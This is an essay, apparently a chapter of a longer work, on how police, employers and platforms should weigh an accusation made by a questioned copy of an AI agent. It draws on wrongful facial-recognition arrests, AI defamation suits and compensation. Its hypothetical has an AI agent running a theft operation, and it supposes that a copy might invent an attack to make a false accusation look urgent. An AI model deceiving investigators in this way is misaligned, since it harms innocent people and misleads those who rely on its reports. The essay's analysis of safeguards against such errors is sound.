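| Voluntary interview | Worry, lost time, perhaps a lawyer's bill | Mostly | The same, if the discreet check hasn't ruled the person out |
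| Suspending access | Lost pay or customers, suspicion at work | Partly, with back pay | Corroboration, except briefly in an emergency |
| Search | Strangers read private messages and go through the home | No | Corroboration, and reason to think the place holds evidence |
| Arrest | Loss of liberty, a police record, perhaps a lost job | No | Corroboration that covers what the person knew as well as what they did |
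| Charge | Months of legal costs and fear of prison | No, though prosecutors can drop the case | A realistic chance of conviction without the copy's word |
| Publishing the name | Suspicion from strangers, possibly for life | Hardly ever | A charge, or a danger to the public that publication would reduce |

An uncorroborated name can justify the first three measures because they change little in the life of an innocent person, who can refuse the interview. From suspension onwards, investigators take away pay, privacy or liberty without the person's agreement, and they can't fully restore what they took.

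The same line follows from comparing costs. Let *p* be the probability that the person is an accomplice, *B* the benefit of acting now if he is, and *H* the harm of acting if he isn't. Acting does more good than harm on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H ÷ (H + B)

Suppose losing an accomplice's phone records would be 50 times as bad as making a company keep an innocent person's records for a month. Investigators should then preserve the records if *p* is above 1/51, or about 2%. For an arrest, they might borrow a ratio from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If arresting an innocent person is ten times as bad as leaving an accomplice free for another week, *p* must be above 10/11, or about 91%. In the example with 400 contacts, a name alone gave a *p*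 of 55%.

People will disagree about these weights, and a detective already convinced of Owen's guilt could easily choose weights that allow the arrest. A fixed rule is therefore safer than a new calculation in each case.

The rule also lets fewer accomplices go than it might seem to. In that example, the copy named about five accomplices and four innocent people. If investigators arrested everyone at once, they would jail all four innocent people. If they first ran four unrelated record searches on each person, at the success and error rates assumed earlier, they would find at least one record for about four of the five accomplices. The chance of finding one for any of the four innocent people would be about 8%.

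Detectives sometimes need a search to find any corroboration. But banks, phone companies and marketplaces hold much of what detectives need, and they can get it through measures short of a search, with a court order where the law requires one.

A police department can require more evidence for an arrest than the law does. American police need probable cause, which courts have never fixed at a percentage. In *Illinois v. Gates*, the Supreme Court spoke of a "fair probability", which 55% might satisfy, so a prosecutor might also object that the law already allows an arrest. But the 55% rests on assumptions that could easily be wrong, and investigators can often improve on it in a few days by checking a payment.

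Investigators need to identify a particular person before taking even the lower measures, and they shouldn't interview everyone called Owen Pritchard to find the right one. If the name is one the AI system tends to produce by default, or has no source in the files, they should only search for signs that such a contact existed.

Investigators should preserve the records before they interview Owen, because if he is an accomplice, the interview will warn him and he may delete his messages. If he declines to talk, his refusal doesn't corroborate the AI's claim.

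### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Police already get names on weak evidence from facial recognition software, which compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Police rules commonly treat these results as leads only, which would place them low on the ladder. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) nevertheless counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect results. The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many correct arrests began the same way, but the cases show how a lead turns into an arrest.

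ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the fullest account of one, setting out Robert Dillon's allegations against the police. In November 2023, at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage as it played on a computer screen, and the sheriff's office apparently used those photographs for its search. In December a sergeant there reported a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

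The 93% figure measures only how alike two images are, not the chance that Dillon was the man. The state's main database held over 38.5 million images in 2022. If one image in a million looked that much like the suspect, a search would find about 38 such images, and the suspect might not be in the database.

The lead officer telephoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. In January 2024 police showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. Two days later, a search of number-plate readers found no record of either of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident.

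On the ladder, the call was a voluntary interview and the plate search was a discreet check. A facial recognition result could justify both, and the results of both counted in Dillon's favour. If the plate readers would have caught a visiting car 70% of the time, finding nothing would cut a 50% chance of guilt to about 23%. The search didn't prove his innocence, since he could have travelled in another car.

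Only the manager's choice pointed the other way, and it wasn't independent of the software's match. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the man police were looking for, and police fill the rest of a line-up with people who look like their suspect. The ACLU of Florida points out that an innocent lookalike will then usually be the closest match to the man the witness remembers. In more than half of the 15 known cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up built this way.

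The officer could also have made better checks. The manager had called the suspect a regular customer, so older footage might have shown his face more clearly. The suspect seemed to have ordered through an app, so the company might have had his phone number or payment details. According to the ACLU, police asked for neither, never showed the girl a photograph, and never looked for the scar in the footage.

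The file shows no work on the case for the next six months. The officer then applied for a warrant without mentioning Dillon's denial, the plate search or the "regular customer". He or she did mention that the manager had picked the same man as the software, so the judge seemed to have two pieces of evidence when there was only one. Deputies arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days later.

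Under the department's rules, facial recognition results were "strictly investigative leads" and officers had to make their own identification. The rules didn't specify what evidence would count, and an officer could easily think that a line-up counted. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a facial recognition result and a photo line-up. A rule for questioned copies should be just as specific and list what doesn't count, such as a second copy's agreement or an identification by a witness who heard the name from a detective.

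The sheriff's office that runs the database denies that it failed to train officers. It told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that its training describes the software as "an investigative tool only" and that the officer was wrong to treat the result as grounds for arrest. The two Jacksonville agencies said they couldn't comment.

### Fargo and "Nick"

In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026), and more than five months in custody altogether.

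MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) explains the mistake. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run the photograph on a fake identity card through facial recognition and passed Lipps's name to Fargo. The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures of the person using the card. A criminal can put anybody's photograph on a fake card, so the police could have been wrong about who committed the fraud even if the software identified the photograph correctly. Similarly, a copy might correctly report that an account used the name Owen Pritchard even though somebody else had opened it.

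Police did not ask which picture the software had searched or find out where Lipps had been. Gall (2026), in *Innocent grandmother spends more than 5 months in jail for AI error*, reports that her lawyer found from her bank records that she was buying things in Tennessee at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* puts the distance at more than 1,200 miles. Police could have looked for such records before arresting her.

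West Fargo had a similar case and the same lead but charged nobody, because its detectives thought the evidence insufficient. Both cities used the same technology, so the difference came from what each department required before acting. Fargo's police chief later banned the use of other departments' facial recognition and apologised for the damage to public trust, but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

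Jalil Richardson's alibi was just as easy to check. The Jacksonville sheriff's office had arrested him over a stolen vehicle, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets showing he had been at work in North Carolina, according to Common Dreams.

Another Jacksonville case came to light in September 2026. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes "Nick", an innocent 38-year-old whose arrest cost him $45,000. A court also separated him from his daughter. A deputy had arrested him in an operation against people who solicit children online. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, reports that the deputy relied on AI to reach her conclusion instead of fully investigating the crime.

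Prosecutors keep a Brady List of officers whose word a court might doubt. They left the deputy off it because the list is generally for officers who have been dishonest or been arrested, not for those who made mistakes. That may be fair to her, but a penalty for lying won't deter an officer who sincerely believes a computer's output. Supervisors have to catch this kind of error before the arrest, for example by asking what evidence would remain if the software were wrong.

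### Employers, platforms and Peter Karlow

An employer can dismiss someone, and a platform can close an account, on evidence that no criminal court would accept. In most American states, an employer needs no reason to dismiss someone. In England, under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), an employer who dismisses someone for misconduct must honestly believe the person did it, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. An employer with only the copy's statement would probably fail that test, but one who also had evidence of a suspicious payment might pass it without being able to prove a crime.

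A warehouse has good reason to apply a lower standard than a criminal court, because it can't send Sam Doyle to prison and has to protect its customers' goods. But a permanent ban may do more harm than a night in a cell to somebody who earns a living through one marketplace account. A ban can also spread if platforms share lists of suspects, so five bans may all rest on one accusation. Before closing an account, platforms should therefore suspend it for a fixed period, give the reason and let the person answer. The European Union's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

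Investigators can get a person dismissed without intending to. If a detective tells a warehouse manager that an AI has named Sam as an accomplice, the manager may dismiss Sam that day. The detective should instead ask for the door records of everyone who worked that week, which will include Sam's without singling him out.

An employer may also read too much into a partial description. In 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the United States and described a Soviet agent, codenamed "Sasha", inside the CIA. He said the agent had a Slavic background and had bugged a building in Europe, and he thought the agent's name began with K. Peter Karlow, a technical officer at the CIA, seemed to fit, and the agency forced him to resign in 1963.

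No court would have convicted Karlow on an initial and an outline of a career. But an agency that searches its staff for someone who fits a short description will probably find one. According to a history published by the CIA, its counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, gave Golitsyn access to personnel files to pick out possible agents. Investigators would make the same mistake if they gave the warehouse's staff files to the copy they were questioning and asked it who seemed to be the driver.

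The description may have been partly right. Many people now think Sasha was Aleksander Kopatzky, who had worked for the CIA and whose name also began with K. In 1988, 25 years after Karlow lost his job, the CIA's director decided that the charges against him had no merit, and the agency gave him an apology, a medal and compensation.

### When an attack is under way

Sometimes investigators have only hours to act. Suppose server logs show that another copy of the agent is still running and has arranged to move more stolen goods tonight. The copy they are questioning says that Sam Doyle will open the loading bay.

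Investigators should first look for steps that don't single anyone out. The warehouse could change the code for the bay, post a guard or delay the delivery. A bank could hold a payment from the agent's account, whoever is due to receive it. These steps work even if the copy has named the wrong person, whereas suspending Sam would then leave the real accomplice free to open the door.

If that isn't enough, the warehouse could block Sam's own access overnight. In the earlier formula, an emergency raises the benefit *B* but doesn't change the probability *p*. If stopping the theft is worth 20 times the harm of an unnecessary suspension, a probability above 1/21, or about 5%, justifies suspending Sam's access. An uncorroborated name can meet that standard, as long as the copy's files show that the agent dealt with Sam.

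The suspension should end automatically, say at noon the next day. Extending it should require new evidence, approved by somebody other than the person who ordered it. If the suspension continued until somebody objected, a busy manager might leave Sam suspended for months. The warehouse should pay him for the shift and tell his colleagues only that it is checking its access system.

The evidence of the emergency also has to come from somewhere other than the copy. Otherwise a copy could invent an attack and falsely name a real person as an accomplice, and the invented attack would seem to justify acting against that person. A copy's unsupported warning about a bomb, like an anonymous phone call, may be a good reason to empty a building, but it doesn't make Sam any more likely to have planted one.

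Even in an emergency, police need corroboration before an arrest. In the United States, an emergency can allow them to act without a warrant, but they generally still need probable cause. If officers find Sam at the bay at midnight, loading boxes from a delivery that the warehouse has cancelled, they have evidence that didn't come from the copy.

### Telling the judge and the defence

Investigators should record on the first day that the name came from an AI system. If they write only that "a source" identified Owen Pritchard, a detective who joins the case later will probably assume that the source is a person who has met him.

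A warrant application should also include the copy's error rate and anything that counts against the accusation, so that the judge can weigh them. It could read: "A copy of the AI system named Owen Pritchard. In tests, the copy named about 1% of uninvolved people. We found no message from him, but his account received £400 from the agent's account on 3 May. He denies involvement." If Dillon's complaint is right, the judge in his case never learned that he had denied everything.

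In the United States, prosecutors must give the defence any important evidence that favours the defendant, under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). But defendants don't always learn enough about the software used against them to challenge it. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives used facial recognition to arrest Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 sale of crack cocaine. The ACLU of Florida reports that the match had a low confidence rating, but an analyst presented Lynch as the likely culprit. Lynch said the match was false, and the courts denied him the material he needed to contest it.

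The defence should hear about the copy even if prosecutors rely only on a bank transfer at trial. The police chose whose accounts to search, and how thoroughly, based on the copy's answer. The copy may also have named other people, one of whom could be the real accomplice. So the defence should get every interview, including those in which the copy named nobody or blamed someone else.

### Repeating the accusation

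Anyone who publishes the copy's accusation may be liable for defamation. In England, a person who repeats a defamatory allegation is generally in the same legal position as the person who first made it, so it is no defence to say that the accusation against Owen came from an AI. An honest report to the police usually has some legal protection, but a post in a staff chat group may not.

The best-known lawsuits over AI accusations are against the companies that run the systems. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the claim was false and didn't publish it. The court also held that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered any damage.

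Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 because AI summaries in search results had said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. It says that customers believed the summaries and cancelled contracts. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta because its AI had linked him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He and Meta settled in August 2025, so the court never decided the claim. In October 2025 he sued Google over other false accusations.

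A police press release about Owen would be much closer to Wolf River's account than to Walters's. Readers would assume that detectives had checked the accusation, and nobody would see the warnings that came with the copy's answer. If police have to appeal for information, they can ask who collected boxes from the warehouse that evening without naming Owen.

### Correcting the files and paying compensation

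Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, used data-protection law instead. In March 2025 noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority that OpenAI had broken the EU rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to order a correction and impose a fine. By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story, but noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model, and that a warning about possible mistakes doesn't make false data accurate.

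Police files can have the same problem. EU law requires police to separate facts from personal assessments as far as possible, and to notify anyone they have sent incorrect data. Investigators should therefore label the copy's accusation as unverified and keep a list of everyone who receives it, so that they can write to each recipient if they clear Owen. They should also keep the old interviews away from any AI system that helps with later cases, because it could read his name there and suggest him again.

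Correction is often slow. The ACLU says it took nearly a year to clear Dillon's arrest from his record. His police photograph stayed on a county website until a television reporter intervened, and other sites kept it even after that. In Nick's case, a judge ordered the authorities to expunge the record, but Payne found a police report that was still available after the order.

Compensation depends largely on whether the person can sue. Randal Reid, whom police jailed for nearly a week after a false facial recognition match, received $200,000 from a Louisiana sheriff's office, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. He first had to bring a federal lawsuit. Dillon says he couldn't work for about a month after his arrest, during the best part of the crab season, and fell behind on rent. Someone in his position needs money long before a court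 decides who was at fault.

Investigators could also follow every step correctly and still suspend or arrest an innocent person. An agency that uses such a copy can measure how often this is likely to happen and set money aside for it. As soon as it clears someone, it should pay for their lost wages, bail and lawyer, without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Sam Doyle, for example, might receive one night's wages.
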